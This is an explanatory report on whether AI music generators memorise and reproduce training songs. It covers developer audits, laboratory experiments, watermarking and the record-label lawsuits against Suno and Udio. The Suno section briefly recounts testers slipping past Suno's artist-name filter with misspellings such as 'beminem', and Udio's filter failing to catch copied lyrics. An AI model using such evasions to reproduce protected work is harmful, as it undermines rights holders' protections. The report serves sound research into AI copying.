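The newest check, from October 2026, is the MixAudio audit by Neutune, a company in Seoul. For each instrument part, the researchers gave the model one or two seconds of the original part and, in most cases, a mix of other parts from the same track. Half of the 994 outputs used inputs from tracks the model had not been trained on, and the rest reused the exact inputs of training tracks, the setting most likely to bring out memorised music. The researchers confirmed 32 copies, or 3.2% of the outputs.

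Neutune's researchers describe uncredited copying as rare because they found only one case in which the system's record omitted the copied recording's owner. But when they generated that part eight more times with different random starting points, it matched the training recording every time. When they removed the accompanying mix, none of eight attempts matched.

The other 31 copies matched the recording that the prompt came from, which was in the catalogue twice. The researchers count these as memorisation but say listening can't establish whether a match came from the prompt or from the model's memory. But the prompt lasted only one or two seconds, and a generated section could last up to 40 seconds. Unless the part was a short loop, the prompt could hardly have contained all its notes, so memory probably explains many of these matches.

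The 3.2% figure may also understate memorisation. When an input came from a training track, the researchers excluded that track from the search. If the model reproduced the whole source part from a two-second excerpt, the audit could detect this only if the catalogue contained a duplicate. Excluding the source track makes sense for finding uncredited copies, but not for measuring how much music the model stores.

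### Why the results differ

| Model | What the developers supplied | Training audio | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MusicLM | Style summary and up to 10 seconds of a training clip | Music, some with vocals | Under 0.2% exact matches; about 1% approximate |
| MusicGen | Description and opening of a training clip | Licensed instrumental music | Rates shown only in a chart |
| Stable Audio 2 | Text | Licensed music and sounds | No copies heard among the 50 closest outputs |
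| Stable Audio Open | Text | Creative Commons recordings, mostly sounds | No copies heard beyond simple sounds |
| YuE | 30 seconds of a training song and its lyrics | Songs from an "in-the-wild" collection | Less similar than real covers; no copying rate |
| MixAudio | 1–2 seconds of a part, usually with other parts of the track | Licensed multitrack recordings | 32 copies in 994 outputs, 31 involving duplicate entries |

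These results do not show that Stable Audio memorises less than MusicLM or MixAudio. Both Stable Audio checks used text prompts, while the checks that found copies used audio. The opening of a song narrows down what comes next far more than a description does. MusicLM produced more matches after longer openings, and MixAudio stopped reproducing its one uncredited recording when the researchers removed the accompanying mix. A model could pass a test with text prompts and still complete a training song when a user uploads the beginning. Stable Audio is also a diffusion model, while MusicLM and MixAudio predict tokens, so the different results could be due to the design, the test or both.

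The measured rate of copying also depends heavily on what counts as a match. MusicLM's rate of approximate matches was at least five times its rate of exact matches for the same kind of prompt. The rate could have been different again if the researchers had searched for the melody in any key or arrangement.

A larger gap in the evidence is that none of these checks gives a copying rate for the kind of lyrics-to-song generation that Suno and Udio offer. Neither Stable Audio model can sing intelligible lyrics, so users can't request a published song by typing in its words. YuE can, but its developers did not report a copying rate. Neutune's researchers did not find copied melodies in new timbres in their own audit, but they expect that a system like theirs would produce them if it had vocals and lyric prompts.

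Licensed training data does not prevent memorisation, since all 32 copies in the MixAudio audit came from a licensed catalogue. But a curated catalogue may contain fewer repeats than a large web collection, where a hit can appear as several uploads, covers and live performances. Repeats made up less than 1% of each Stable Audio collection, so models trained on scraped music may copy more than models trained on collections like these. None of the developers tested this by training the same model on both kinds of data.

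None of these checks measured copying in ordinary use. The Stable Audio 2 check came closest because it included 586 descriptions from outside the training data, but those did not come from the service's users. All the other prompts came from training data or, in MixAudio's case, from recordings of existing tracks. The rates could therefore be well above or below a typical user's risk.

### Commercial systems without a published check

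The list in *Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs* includes no memorisation check from Suno, Udio or ElevenLabs, the maker of Eleven Music. These companies may have run internal tests, but outsiders cannot assess unpublished results. A service that has both its training recordings and its users' prompts could measure copying in ordinary use far more directly than an outside researcher could.

Google appears on the list only for MusicLM. In *Live Music Models* (2025), Google DeepMind's Lyria Team presented two newer systems: Magenta RealTime, which anyone can download, and Lyria RealTime, which Google offers as an online service. The team trained Magenta RealTime on about 190,000 hours of mostly instrumental stock music. The paper's main experiments measure sound quality, how well the music follows prompts, and transitions between styles, but not memorisation.

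Stability AI's earlier checks do not show whether its current models copy their training data either. *Stable Audio 3* (Evans, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes a new family of models trained on Creative Commons sounds and 806,284 recordings from AudioSparx, the same supplier and number of files as for Stable Audio 2. The largest model's diffusion network has 2.7 billion adjustable weights, up from 1.1 billion in Stable Audio 2, and its training includes additional stages. The paper reports results for quality, speed and editing, but no memorisation test.

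The developers say that using licensed and Creative Commons data lets artists use the models "without legal concerns", but a model can still copy songs it was licensed to train on.

ACE-Step's developers are more cautious and warn about unintentional infringement, but they do not say how large the risk is. They leave the checking to users, who cannot search the undocumented training songs.

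## Laboratory experiments on why music models memorise

Developers' checks can reveal copies but rarely show what caused them. To find causes, researchers train several versions of a model and change one thing at a time, such as the number of training recordings or how often one recording appears. Few have done this with music, so much of the evidence comes from text and image models. The comparison is reasonable because MusicGen predicts tokens like a language model, and Stable Audio removes noise like many image generators.

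### When the best prediction is a copy

A music generator learns p(x|c), the probability of the audio x given the prompt c. Training pushes the model to match the frequencies in its data. If n(c) training recordings fit the prompt and n(x,c) of them are copies of x, the training score is best when p(x|c) = n(x,c) / n(c).

Suppose a collection of a million recordings includes 1,000 slow country waltzes, and Pickett's recording of "Gravel Tuesday" is one of them. The table shows how often a model that fitted this collection perfectly would return her recording.

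| Prompt | Recordings that fit | Copies of Pickett's recording | Chance of getting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Slow country waltz" | 1,000 | 1 | 0.1% |
| The same, after 99 more uploads of her recording | 1,099 | 100 | 9.1% |
| "Slow country waltz, pedal steel, rueful female singer" | 20 | 1 | 5% |
| The full lyrics of "Gravel Tuesday" | 1 | 1 | 100% |

This model would never produce anything new, because a perfect fit leaves no probability for music outside the collection. Adding another 1,000 waltzes would halve the figure in the first row but leave the last at 100%. A larger collection makes Pickett's recording less likely to come up in response to a general request, but no less likely when someone types in Alder's words.

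Real models fit their data far less closely, partly because they lack the space to store it all. MusicGen's 20,000 hours of training music come to about 14 billion tokens, or 158 billion bits. Its smallest version has 300 million weights, which could hold about 6% of that even if each stored 32 bits of music. Music is repetitive, so a model could store it more compactly, but it would still have to predict most recordings from patterns they share. It has room for individual songs, since three minutes of music takes only about 400,000 bits.

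To copy a song exactly, a model must also give every correct token a probability very close to 1. Thirty seconds of music contains 1,500 of MusicGen's coarsest tokens. If the model gave each correct token a probability of 0.99, the chance of generating all of them would be 0.99¹⁵⁰⁰, or about three in ten million. At 0.9999, the chance would be 86%. A little extra training on one song could therefore greatly increase how often the model reproduces it exactly. A tune can be recognisable without every token matching, so it could appear at lower probabilities.

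Diffusion models have the same problem. Kaiser and Kollmann (2026) explain in *Beyond Sample Copying* that the best possible noise remover predicts a weighted average of the training items yᵢ, Σwᵢyᵢ / Σwᵢ. The weights are wᵢ = exp(−‖x − yᵢ‖² / 2σ²), where x is the noisy input and σ is the noise level, so items closer to the input count for more.

If the only training items are the numbers 0 and 1 and the noisy input is 0.4, the model's prediction, a weighted average of the two items, is 0.475 at σ = 1 but 0.00005 at σ = 0.1. As the noise falls, the prediction approaches one training item. If the item 1 appeared ten times in the data, the prediction at σ = 1 would be 0.90. A prompt limits the average to the items that fit it, and if only one does, the model returns that item.

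Trained networks only approximate this ideal, and Kaiser and Kollmann conclude that the networks' ability to produce anything new must come from the approximation. The experiments below test what brings a model closer to the ideal.

### Training-set size

The most direct audio experiment is by Bralios, Wichern and colleagues (2023), in *Generation or Replication*. They studied TANGO, a diffusion model that turns captions into sound, using AudioCaps, a collection of about 45,000 captioned clips roughly ten seconds long. They compared a version trained on the full collection with versions they trained on 1,000 and 5,000 clips. They then generated a sound from every training caption and searched for copies, which they defined as nearly identical complex patterns of pitch and timing. They did not count steady noise or constant tones.

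With 1,000 training clips, over 90% of the outputs were almost identical to a training clip. With 5,000, the researchers confirmed 57 copies, or about 1% of outputs. With the full collection, they found about a dozen possible copies with each of their two search methods, and estimated that 5 to 10 outputs in 10,000 were copies.

One method compared coarse spectrograms and the other CLAP embeddings. The researchers preferred spectrograms mainly because they separated copies from other sounds more clearly in the smallest model. In the 5,000-clip model, the spectrogram method found 31 copies and the CLAP method found 28, but only two copies were found by both. Either method alone would have missed about half of the known copies, and both may have missed others.

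The clips contain general sounds such as speech, sneezes and snoring, not songs, so the experiment can't show whether a model would re-create a melody with a new singer. It also doesn't separate the effect of training set size from the effect of repetition. All three versions trained for 62,200 steps, so the one with the smallest training set processed each clip about 45 times as often as the one with the largest. *An Inversion-based Measure of Memorization for Diffusion Models* (2024) criticises earlier image studies for the same problem.

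Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, separated the two causes using small greyscale photographs of faces. They trained networks on sets of 128 to 32,768 photographs. Image quality levelled off after about 100,000 steps regardless of the size of the set, but copying began after about 300 steps per photograph, or 300,000 steps for a set of 1,000. The researchers also ran a test that used the whole set at every step, so that every network had processed each photograph equally often. Larger sets still delayed copying, so the size of the set matters in itself.

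*Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (2026) conjectures that most practical image collections are so large that training ends long before widespread copying would begin. The 300-step figure doesn't apply to audio, though. The smallest version of TANGO was copying nearly everything after 62 steps per clip, perhaps because it had captions or a larger network.

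There is little evidence from music itself. When Barnett and colleagues retrained VampNet on 30,550 songs, 4% of its original training set, the average similarity between its outputs and their closest training clips barely rose. But the average could hide a few copies, and even 30,550 songs may be enough to prevent widespread copying.

### Repeated songs

A large training collection makes any one song less likely to be memorised, but this protection is weaker for a song that appears many times. The best evidence on repeats comes from text. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted passages into the training data of language models. They chose at random which passages to insert and whether each would appear once or 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, so differences between the passages can't easily explain the results.

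The models memorised passages better the more often the passages appeared, but the same number of repeats had less effect in a collection five times as large. A model given the passages only in the first quarter of training had forgotten them by the end, while one given them in the last quarter memorised more than usual. If music models behave in the same way, songs used late in training are more likely to be memorised.

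Image models can often copy images that are repeated in their training data while otherwise producing new ones. López Amado, Fumero and Locatello (2026), in *From Modes to Memories*, repeated 64 images between 2 and 800 times in a standard collection of 50,000. The repeats made up between a fifth and a quarter of the training data, but a third of the 50,000 images the model generated were copies of them. *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space* (2025) also reports that models copy duplicated images while producing new ones elsewhere. A music generator with a low overall rate of copying could therefore still copy a few hits often.

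In a second experiment, López Amado and colleagues added images to a training set of 10,000 and generated 100,000 outputs from each of two models. They found copies only of images that appeared about eight times or more. They also tested the networks directly by feeding an image through a network repeatedly at a fixed noise level. A memorised image stays much the same, while other images gradually change.

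Among the added images that the models had never generated, the share this test flagged ranged from 22% of those that resembled the rest of the collection to 88% of the most unusual. It wrongly flagged about 5% of images that the models had not trained on. A model can thus show strong signs of having trained on an unusual image that it almost never generates. Something similar might be true of music models and obscure, distinctive records, but none of these studies tested that.

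Studies of audio models have mostly found no link between repeated training clips and copying. Bralios and colleagues found 88 groups of duplicate clips in AudioCaps, but no outputs that copied them. Evans and colleagues found 5,566 repeated recordings in Stable Audio 2's training data and heard no copies of them in its output. These results don't rule out that repetition leads to copying. The AudioCaps groups averaged only three clips each, well below the eight or so repeats at which copies appeared in the image experiment. A stronger test would be to insert songs into a music collection a known number of times, as Wei and colleagues did with text.

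The captions on repeated training examples also affect copying. In *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models*, Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2023) further trained an image generator on collections with repeated images. More repeats generally led to more copying when every copy of an image had the same caption, but to slightly less when the captions differed.

Ten uploads of "Gravel Tuesday" might have ten different style descriptions, which would weaken the link between any one description and the recording, but they would all have the same lyrics. Covers would add more examples of Alder's words with Alder's tune, sung by different people. A lyrics-to-song model trained on the uploads and covers might learn the melody better than it learned any one performance, and produce something like a new cover. This is an inference from the image results, but it fits the informal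 observation by Vohra and colleagues that some ACE-Step outputs kept a song's structure while changing its voice and instruments.

### Model size

Larger models memorise more in both text and image experiments. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) prompted four sizes of the language model GPT-Neo with the beginnings of passages from their training data. They counted a passage as memorised if the model produced the next 50 tokens exactly. A tenfold increase in model size raised the share of memorised passages by 19 percentage points.

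To check whether larger models were simply better at guessing, the researchers also tested GPT-2, a similar model trained on different text. It completed about 6% of the passages, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size. Most of GPT-2's successes were predictable sequences such as lists of numbers. The researchers deliberately included many heavily repeated passages, so the 40% is not the share of all training text that the model memorised.

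In the faces experiment by Bonnaire and colleagues, doubling the width of the network roughly halved the training time before copying began. The corresponding evidence for music is a chart of memorisation in three sizes of MusicGen, but the model's developers did not state the rates. It is therefore reasonable to expect larger music generators to memorise more, but published experiments have barely tested this.

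### Specific prompts

A prompt can make a model reproduce a memorised item by ruling out other continuations. Carlini and colleagues extracted 33% of their test passages from the largest GPT-Neo model when they supplied 50 tokens of the original, and 65% when they supplied 450. The longer prompts revealed memorisation that the shorter ones missed. The researchers point out that limiting prompt length would make copying less likely, but that auditors need long prompts to find out what a model has memorised.

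In an experiment with images, Somepalli and colleagues varied only the captions. Copying was lowest when every image had the caption "An image" and highest when each had its own description. Unique captions made of random words led to an intermediate amount of copying. A unique caption therefore seems to help a model retrieve a stored image most when it also describes the image. *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* (2026) reports that other researchers have found that uninformative labels can also encourage memorisation.

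The best-supported cause in music is giving the model more of the original song. *MusicLM* reports more matches when the model was given longer openings, and *Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs* describes one recording that the generator reproduced only when it also received the accompanying parts. Vohra and colleagues cite an experiment by Roh and colleagues in which a song's exact lyrics were enough to make YuE replicate it.

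Somepalli and colleagues also measured copying in ordinary use, which none of the music developers' checks did. They took 100,000 prompts written by users of an image generator and ran them through Stable Diffusion 2.1. About 1.2% of the outputs closely resembled one of the 400 million training images they searched. Some of these were false matches between simple textures, but the search covered only about 40% of the training data and could miss copies.

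### Watermarks that survive training

Most musicians can't inspect a company's training data. *Watermarking Training Data of Music Generation Models* (Epple, Shilov and colleagues, 2024) investigates whether musicians could add a hidden signal to their recordings before release and later detect it in a generator's output.

The researchers further trained two copies of the smallest MusicGen model on the same ten-second music clips, but for one copy they added a watermark to half of the clips, or about 2,100. They then added the same watermark to the openings of 200 clips outside the training set and had both models continue each opening for ten seconds. A detector scored each continuation for the presence of the watermark.

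The results are AUC values. An AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen output from the watermarked model scores higher than one from the clean model, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. An AUC of 0.71 does not mean that 71% of outputs contained the watermark.

| Watermark in half the training clips | Effect on the sound | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Constant tone at 10 Hz | Below the range of human hearing | 0.71 |
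| Constant tone at 440 Hz | Audible | 0.78 |
| AudioSeal, applied once | Designed to be inaudible | 0.49 |
| AudioSeal, applied 50 times | Heavy distortion | 0.71 |

AudioSeal is a program that adds a different pattern to each recording. MusicGen's audio encoder was a major reason it failed here. When the researchers just compressed watermarked clips with the encoder and restored them, AudioSeal's own detector was right only 57% of the time. Compression had mostly removed the pattern, so there was little of it left for the model to learn.

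The tones did better, but the test made them easier to find because the prompts already contained the tone. Even the clean model sometimes continued it, though the watermarked model did so more often and more loudly. The watermarked model had learned to continue its particular tone, not just any tone. When a model trained on a 440 Hz tone was prompted with an 880 Hz tone, the AUC was only 0.51.

One variation came closer to testing memorisation, because the correct continuation was not in the prompt. The researchers used a tone that switched from 440 to 880 Hz after five seconds, and checked whether the model would make the switch. The AUC was about 0.57 with one continuation per prompt, and rose to 0.73 when they generated 20 and kept the highest-scoring one. An inaudible version of the switch did not work.

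A watermark can survive in a model's output even if the output copies none of the watermarked music. About 2,100 clips contained the same tone, so the model could learn it as a general feature of the sound, much as it might learn that country recordings often contain pedal steel. Finding the tone in an output is evidence that the training data included watermarked recordings, but doesn't show which ones. A model could also re-create Alder's chorus in a new recording without the watermark.

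The method would also be hard to use against a commercial service. The AUC fell to 0.68 when only 10% of the clips contained the 440 Hz tone. It was still above chance when 1% did, but a typical musician's recordings would make up far less than 1% of a commercial collection. A company could remove the 10 Hz tone with a simple filter, and outsiders have no clean copy of Suno's model for comparison.

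### Artist identity inside a lyrics-to-song model

Vohra and colleagues looked for traces of artists, rather than watermarks, in ACE-Step 1.5. Their classifier identified the artist from activity in the model's lyric encoder for 34.4% of songs, but much less often from the generated audio.

The researchers traced this information through the model. The encoder starts from the output of a general-purpose text model, and the classifier was right 15.3% of the time using that output. Accuracy rose to 36.1% by the encoder's fifth layer, so training on songs seems to have added information that helps distinguish artists. In the diffusion network, accuracy started at chance because the input was pure noise. It rose sharply in the first layers, where cross-attention brings in the lyrics, and fell to between 10% and 14% in the last layers.

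Genre explains part of the result, since a classifier could identify the genre from the encoder 76.4% of the time. But when the researchers compared only the 20 artists within each genre, accuracy in identifying the artist still ranged from 33.8% for country to 58.5% for hip-hop, compared with 5% by chance. Vocabulary mattered a good deal in hip-hop, where word frequencies alone gave 40.3% accuracy.

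None of this proves that ACE-Step copied a song. In each round of testing, the classifier learned from four-fifths of the songs and then identified the artists of the rest, so it must have used features that an artist's songs share, such as themes or phrasing. A generated track that a classifier can link to Pickett may therefore share only her general style.

The comparison with individual recordings is more relevant to copying. When ACE-Step's planning step was on, the original was among the ten closest of 2,000 recordings for 5.5% of outputs, more than twice the rate when it was off. The researchers suggest that the planner's style description may trigger recognition of a particular song.

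The rest of the ranking suggests that copying is only part of the explanation. If 5% of the outputs were clear copies, with the original always ranked near the top, and the original's rank were random for the others, it would be among the closest 100 recordings for about 10% of outputs. The actual figure with the planner on was 21%. Many outputs therefore resembled the original more than chance would predict, but not closely enough to put it near the top. Some may be partial copies that the program recognised poorly. Others may resemble the original because the same lyrics suggest a similar mood, tempo or arrangement.

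ACE-Step's training data is undocumented, so it is also unclear whether the model trained on these songs. The researchers did not run the same test on songs released after the model was trained. If the model's outputs matched those songs just as often, memorisation could not explain the matches.

Membership inference tries to work out from a model's behaviour whether a particular item was in its training data, but it doesn't yet solve this problem. In *Assessing the Effectiveness of Membership Inference on Generative Music*, Chow and Samiullah (2025) tried several existing methods on MuseGAN, an older music generator, and found that music was "fairly resilient" to them. *Auditing Training Data in Generative Music Models via Black-Box Membership Inference* (2026) describes earlier tests on audio generators. With single clips and a large model, AudioLDM2, the tests performed close to chance,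 but they were more successful with the smaller TANGO. Combining results from many clips also helped, so the approach is more promising for a label with a large catalogue than for a songwriter with one song.

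## What American rights holders say they obtained from Suno and Udio

The laboratory experiments suggest that copying is most likely when a song appears many times in the training data and the user supplies its lyrics. People in the music business have tried this on Suno and Udio with famous songs. On 24 June 2024 Universal, Sony and Warner, the three major record companies, sued Suno in Massachusetts and Udio in New York, listing dozens of generated tracks that they said resembled their recordings. UMG Recordings' *Complaint* (2024), the filing against Suno, gives the prompts for many of the tracks and shows some tracks beside the originals in musical notation. The resemblances are the labels' allegations, but the labels gave the court the audio on a thumb drive.

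### How the labels tested Suno

The labels wrote prompts that described a well-known recording by its decade, genre, subject and artist, and they entered the song's original lyrics. They say they supplied the lyrics to bring out similarities in melody and rhythm. These are the songs for which they list several outputs:

| Song | Style prompt | Outputs listed | Closest match, according to the labels |
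|---|---|---|---|
| "Johnny B. Goode" (Chuck Berry) | 1950s rock and blues terms, no names | 29 | Melody of the first two lines |
| "Sway" (Michael Bublé) | "canadian smooth male singer 2004 jazz pop buble sway latin mambo minor key" | 12 | Opening words identical, rhythm nearly so throughout |
| "Rock Around the Clock" (Bill Haley) | "1954 rock and roll bill haley comets" | 10 | Melody of the title line |
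| "Great Balls of Fire" (Jerry Lee Lewis) | "1950s rock and roll, jerry lee lewis, sun studio" | 10 | Large leap up to the word "great" |
| "The Thrill Is Gone" (B.B. King) | Blues terms, with "king of the blues" and "1969" | 6 | Pitches of the title phrase |

For "Johnny B. Goode", the labels typed "1950s rock and roll, rhythm & blues, 12 bar blues, rockabilly", asked for an energetic male singer who plays guitar, and added Chuck Berry's lyrics. The style prompt did not include Berry's name or the song's title. Two of the resulting tracks are titled "Deep down in Louisiana close to New Orle", the first 40 characters of the lyrics.

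The labels transcribed passages from these tracks and from Berry's recording, and moved Berry's melody into the key of the Suno track so readers could compare them note by note. They coloured a note red if its pitch and rhythm both matched the original, and orange if only one did. In one track they found the rhythm of Berry's chorus and the same melodic shape on "go Johnny, go, go". In the other, the melody of the first two lines was almost identical to Berry's, with two slight changes of rhythm and a switch between major and minor.

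Changing the key is fair, but some of the labels' other choices make matches easier to find. They counted a note as the same pitch even if it had changed from major to minor. They also counted matches in rhythm alone, although two singers with the same words often stress the same syllables. And they could choose which passages to compare, so they matched the first phrase of the "Thrill Is Gone" track to the third time King sings it.

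The labels do not say how many tracks they generated to find these. Suno's website returns two tracks per request, so the 29 "Johnny B. Goode" outputs took at least 15 requests. The share of tracks that resembled the song could be nearly all, if the labels generated 30, or about 1%, if they generated 3,000. Readers therefore can't calculate a copying rate from the exhibits, even for prompts that include the full lyrics.

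### Newton-Rex's tests and the role of chance

Two months before the lawsuits, the composer Ed Newton-Rex published similar tests of Suno's v3 model. He runs Fairly Trained, a non-profit that promotes licensed training data, and believes that training without permission infringes copyright. He gives his prompts in *Suno is a music AI company* and says the matches generally came in the first two tracks he generated.

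Suno produced a "Galileo" line similar to Queen's in pitch, register and style when given the lyrics of "Bohemian Rhapsody" and the style "70s british rock". When the lyrics were from Oasis's "Wonderwall", one line had the original's pattern of intervals and another had its pattern of pitches. The first five pitches of a track made with the lyrics of "Tracks of My Tears" matched the original, as did the first three notes of a track made with the lyrics of ABBA's "The Winner Takes It All".

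These matches differ greatly in strength as evidence of copying. If, as a rough guide, three notes are about equally likely at each point in a pop melody, three notes in a row would match by chance one time in 27 (3³), and five notes one time in 243 (3⁵). Comparing the openings of 40 sung phrases in a song would then produce one or two three-note matches by chance, but a five-note match in only about one song in six. The ABBA match is therefore almost no evidence of copying, and the "Tracks of My Tears" match is only suggestive. The first two lines of "Johnny B. Goode" have about 25 syllables. Melodies in that style repeat notes a lot, which makes chance matches more likely, but a near-match of that length is still very hard to explain by chance.

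Matching chords are weaker evidence of copying than matching melodies. When Newton-Rex entered the lyrics of Rick Astley's "Never Gonna Give You Up", Suno produced a song with almost the same chords as Gloria Gaynor's "I Will Survive". Those chords follow the circle of fifths, as the chords of many older songs do, including "Autumn Leaves". The test also shows that entering a hit's lyrics doesn't always reproduce its music.

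Newton-Rex does not say how many songs he tried, but his remark about the first two tracks suggests roughly how often matches occurred. If only 5% of tracks contained a match, he would have found one in the first two tracks for about one song in ten, and would have had to try about 50 songs to collect his five melodic examples. So either he tried many songs, or matches were fairly common for hit songs like these when he supplied the lyrics.

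Neither the labels nor Newton-Rex reported a control test, which would settle much of this question. A tester could enter lyrics from songs written after Suno trained the model, ask for the same styles, and have musicians compare the results with the real melodies by the same rules. If the melodies matched as often as in the original tests, words and genre would explain the resemblance.

### Copies that nobody asked for

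In a few examples, the prompt did not include lyrics from the song that turned up. One Suno user asked for an instrumental in the style "chicago drill" and got a track in which a voice says "It's Yung Slim". Yung Slim is a real rapper, and Newton-Rex found that the track's bass line matched the one in the rapper's song "Dead One". Chicago drill is a narrow style, so relatively few training recordings may have fitted the prompt. A short description might then work almost like a request for one song.

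The labels also found producer tags, which are short spoken or sung signatures that producers and artists put on their recordings. They say that a Suno track called "Rains of Castamere" opens with the tag of the producer CashMoneyAP, although the prompt did not mention him. A model is unlikely to produce that name by chance, so the tag is good evidence that recordings with it were in the training data. It is weaker evidence that the model memorised any particular song, because a producer may put the same tag on hundreds of recordings, giving the model many chances to learn it.

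In another of the labels' examples, a track titled "Jason Derulo", a voice sings his name the way he does on his records, which is less surprising given the title.

The labels say that the prompt "70s pop" produced a Suno track called "Prancing Queen", with vocals that even a devoted ABBA fan would struggle to distinguish from the band's. This is probably the track Newton-Rex had already described, which had the same title and style prompt. If so, he had also given Suno the complete lyrics of "Dancing Queen".

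### Udio, and generated lyrics

The labels used similar methods on Udio. One prompt, "my tempting 1964 girl smokey sing hitsville soul pop", hints at the Temptations, the songwriter Smokey Robinson and the Motown label. Given this prompt and the group's lyrics, Udio produced "Sunshine Melody", which the labels called instantly recognisable as resembling "My Girl", according to Lewis Silkin (2024). Other outputs resembled Green Day's "American Idiot", Bublé's "Sway" and Mariah Carey's "All I Want for Christmas Is You", according to AI Law Wiki's *UMG Recordings, Inc. v. Uncharted Labs, Inc* (Uncharted Labs is Udio's legal name).

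In *Yes… Udio's output resembles copyrighted music, too*, Newton-Rex describes tests in which Udio supplied the lyrics itself. He asked Udio to continue the opening of a well-known hit, hinted at the group with the made-up rhyme "smeetles", and got lyrics from the Beatles' "Yesterday". Variations on this prompt produced lyrics by Elton John, the Eagles, Coldplay, ABBA and Oasis. In one case, Udio's filter recognised and replaced Coldplay's name, but the track still contained the band's lyrics. Because he openly asked for famous songs, the results are poor evidence about ordinary use. Udio might also have used another company's language model to write the lyrics, in which case they would not be evidence of what its music model memorised.

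The trade publication Complete Music Update asked Suno's lyric tool, ReMi, for a 1980s Australian pop song about Indigenous rights in the style of Midnight Oil. ReMi returned nearly the exact words of the band's "Beds Are Burning", according to Kill The DJ's *Suno lyric generator accused of copying famous songs*. The music did not resemble the original.

A user acting in good faith might ask a tool for lyrics, unknowingly receive published ones, and pass them to the music generator. The labels also obtained their closest matches this way, by entering published lyrics. The generator did not reproduce the tune in this test, but it could for a song that the model has memorised more strongly.

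### Suno's replies

Suno (2024) answered the labels' complaint on 1 August 2024, calling their prompts an effort to "misuse the tool" and "unrepresentative of what real people do with Suno". This is a good objection to any claim about how often users receive copies, because few people paste in the lyrics of "Johnny B. Goode" and ask for rockabilly, and the labels chose which results to show.

The labels typed Berry's words into the prompt but not his tune, and a prompt can only bring out a tune that the model is able to produce. Their use of his lyrics is therefore a poor objection to the claim that the model stores songs. Auditors of language models also prompt with long extracts of the original to find out what a model can produce. The Yung Slim track and the CashMoneyAP tag came from prompts that did not ask for them, although two anecdotes from a service with more than ten million users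 are weak evidence of how often this happens.

Suno also argued that the labels broke its terms of service, which require users to have the rights to whatever they submit. It added that the labels had apparently infringed the publishers' copyright themselves by entering Berry's lyrics. A breach might affect who is liable for a particular track, but it can't explain how the melody got into the track. The argument also wouldn't apply to someone who typed only "chicago drill".

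Suno told the court that it had designed its tool not to process requests that name an artist. The filter evidently existed, but it was easy to get round in early 2024. The labels' prompts included "bill haley comets", "jerry lee lewis" and "disco abba pop". Newton-Rex found that Suno refused well-known names but accepted a misspelling, "beminem", and produced rapping that sounded like Eminem.

Suno also replied that its model is not a library and does not stitch together samples. The labels' transcriptions are consistent with this, since they compare melodies and rhythms, which a model could generate without copying audio. Of the labels' exhibits, the producer tags come closest to reused audio. An audio fingerprint might show whether a tag reproduces the fine detail of a recording, but the labels relied on how the tags sound.

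Under section 114(b), the absence of samples helps Suno against record labels but not against songwriters.

Suno's main technical argument was that its model holds statistical information about styles, such as how drum beats vary between genres. Reuters' *Music labels sue AI companies Suno, Udio for US copyright infringement* (2024) quotes its chief executive, Mikey Shulman, as saying that Suno's technology was designed "not to memorize and regurgitate pre-existing content". But a model can store a song by learning patterns, for example if it learns that certain notes almost always follow certain words, and only one song has those words.

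Evidence of copying is stronger when an output contains more of the original song than its style would predict. The labels say that the melody leaps up to the word "great" in all ten "Great Balls of Fire" tracks. A singer might choose a high note there anyway, since it is the climax of the line. Ten out of ten would still be impressive in a random sample, but the labels selected these tracks, perhaps for that leap.

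The labels argued that the similarities were "only possible" because Suno had copied Universal's recording of Chuck Berry's "Johnny B. Goode". Suno's most effective reply was that Spotify has hundreds of recordings of the song, and the model could have learned its rhythm and melody from any of them. The similarities therefore don't prove that Suno copied Berry's own recording. But the model still appears to have learned Berry's tune, and a songwriter has little reason to care whether it did so from the original or a cover.

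### Why the labels sued over training

The labels presented the tracks mainly to prove what Suno had trained on. Before the lawsuit, Suno had called its training data "confidential business information", so the labels tried to infer its contents from the outputs. They said they were "not presently alleging" that the outputs infringed their recordings, unless discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial, showed that the tracks recaptured parts of those recordings. They kept that reservation in UMG Recordings' *First Amended Complaint* (2026), filed on 25 August 2026, after they gained access to the training data.

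Much of this caution comes from what the labels own. They sued as owners of recordings, but most of their exhibits show copied melodies, which are part of the composition. Suno pointed out that the composition "Johnny B. Goode" apparently belongs to two publishers that were not part of the case. A claim over training avoids this problem because it concerns copies of the recordings themselves. It also covers every recording in the training data, including those the model never reproduces.

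The labels asked for up to $150,000 per recording. The first case covers 560 recordings, so damages could reach $84 million.

Suno has used the labels' decision not to challenge the outputs against them, calling it a concession that would "ultimately prove fatal". It argues that copying music in a process hidden from the public, to develop a tool that makes non-infringing music, is fair use. It cited rulings that allowed Google to scan library books for a search index and a games company to copy Sega's code to make compatible games. *Copyright Law's Nuances Pose Challenges to AI Music Suits* reports that Udio has also stressed that the labels do not claim to have obtained an identical version of any song.

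Those older cases help Suno less if its outputs contain protected songs. The exhibits may therefore matter more for fair use than for their original purpose of showing that Suno trained on the labels' recordings. Suno largely removed the need for that evidence when it admitted, in its answer to the complaint, that it had trained on tens of millions of recordings that "presumably included" some owned by the labels.

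Other claimants, including the country singer Tony Justice, have challenged the outputs directly. His claim over outputs survived Suno's motion to dismiss in August 2026.

### The second lawsuits and Suno v6

Access to Suno's training data led to a much larger claim. In May 2026 the labels asked to add about 60,000 recordings to the first case, by artists including Billy Joel and Billie Eilish, according to Law360's *UMG Recordings, Inc. et al v. Suno, Inc. et al*. Judge Saylor refused on 18 August and suggested a separate lawsuit. Universal and Sony filed one on 18 September over 60,202 recordings that they say they identified through discovery, according to PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026). At $150,000 per recording, damages would total about $9 billion. Warner had settled with Suno in November 2025.

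A list of training files is far better evidence than a matching melody that a particular recording was in the training data, but it doesn't show whether the model memorised the recording. Suno's models might be able to reproduce thousands of the 60,202 songs, or only a few.

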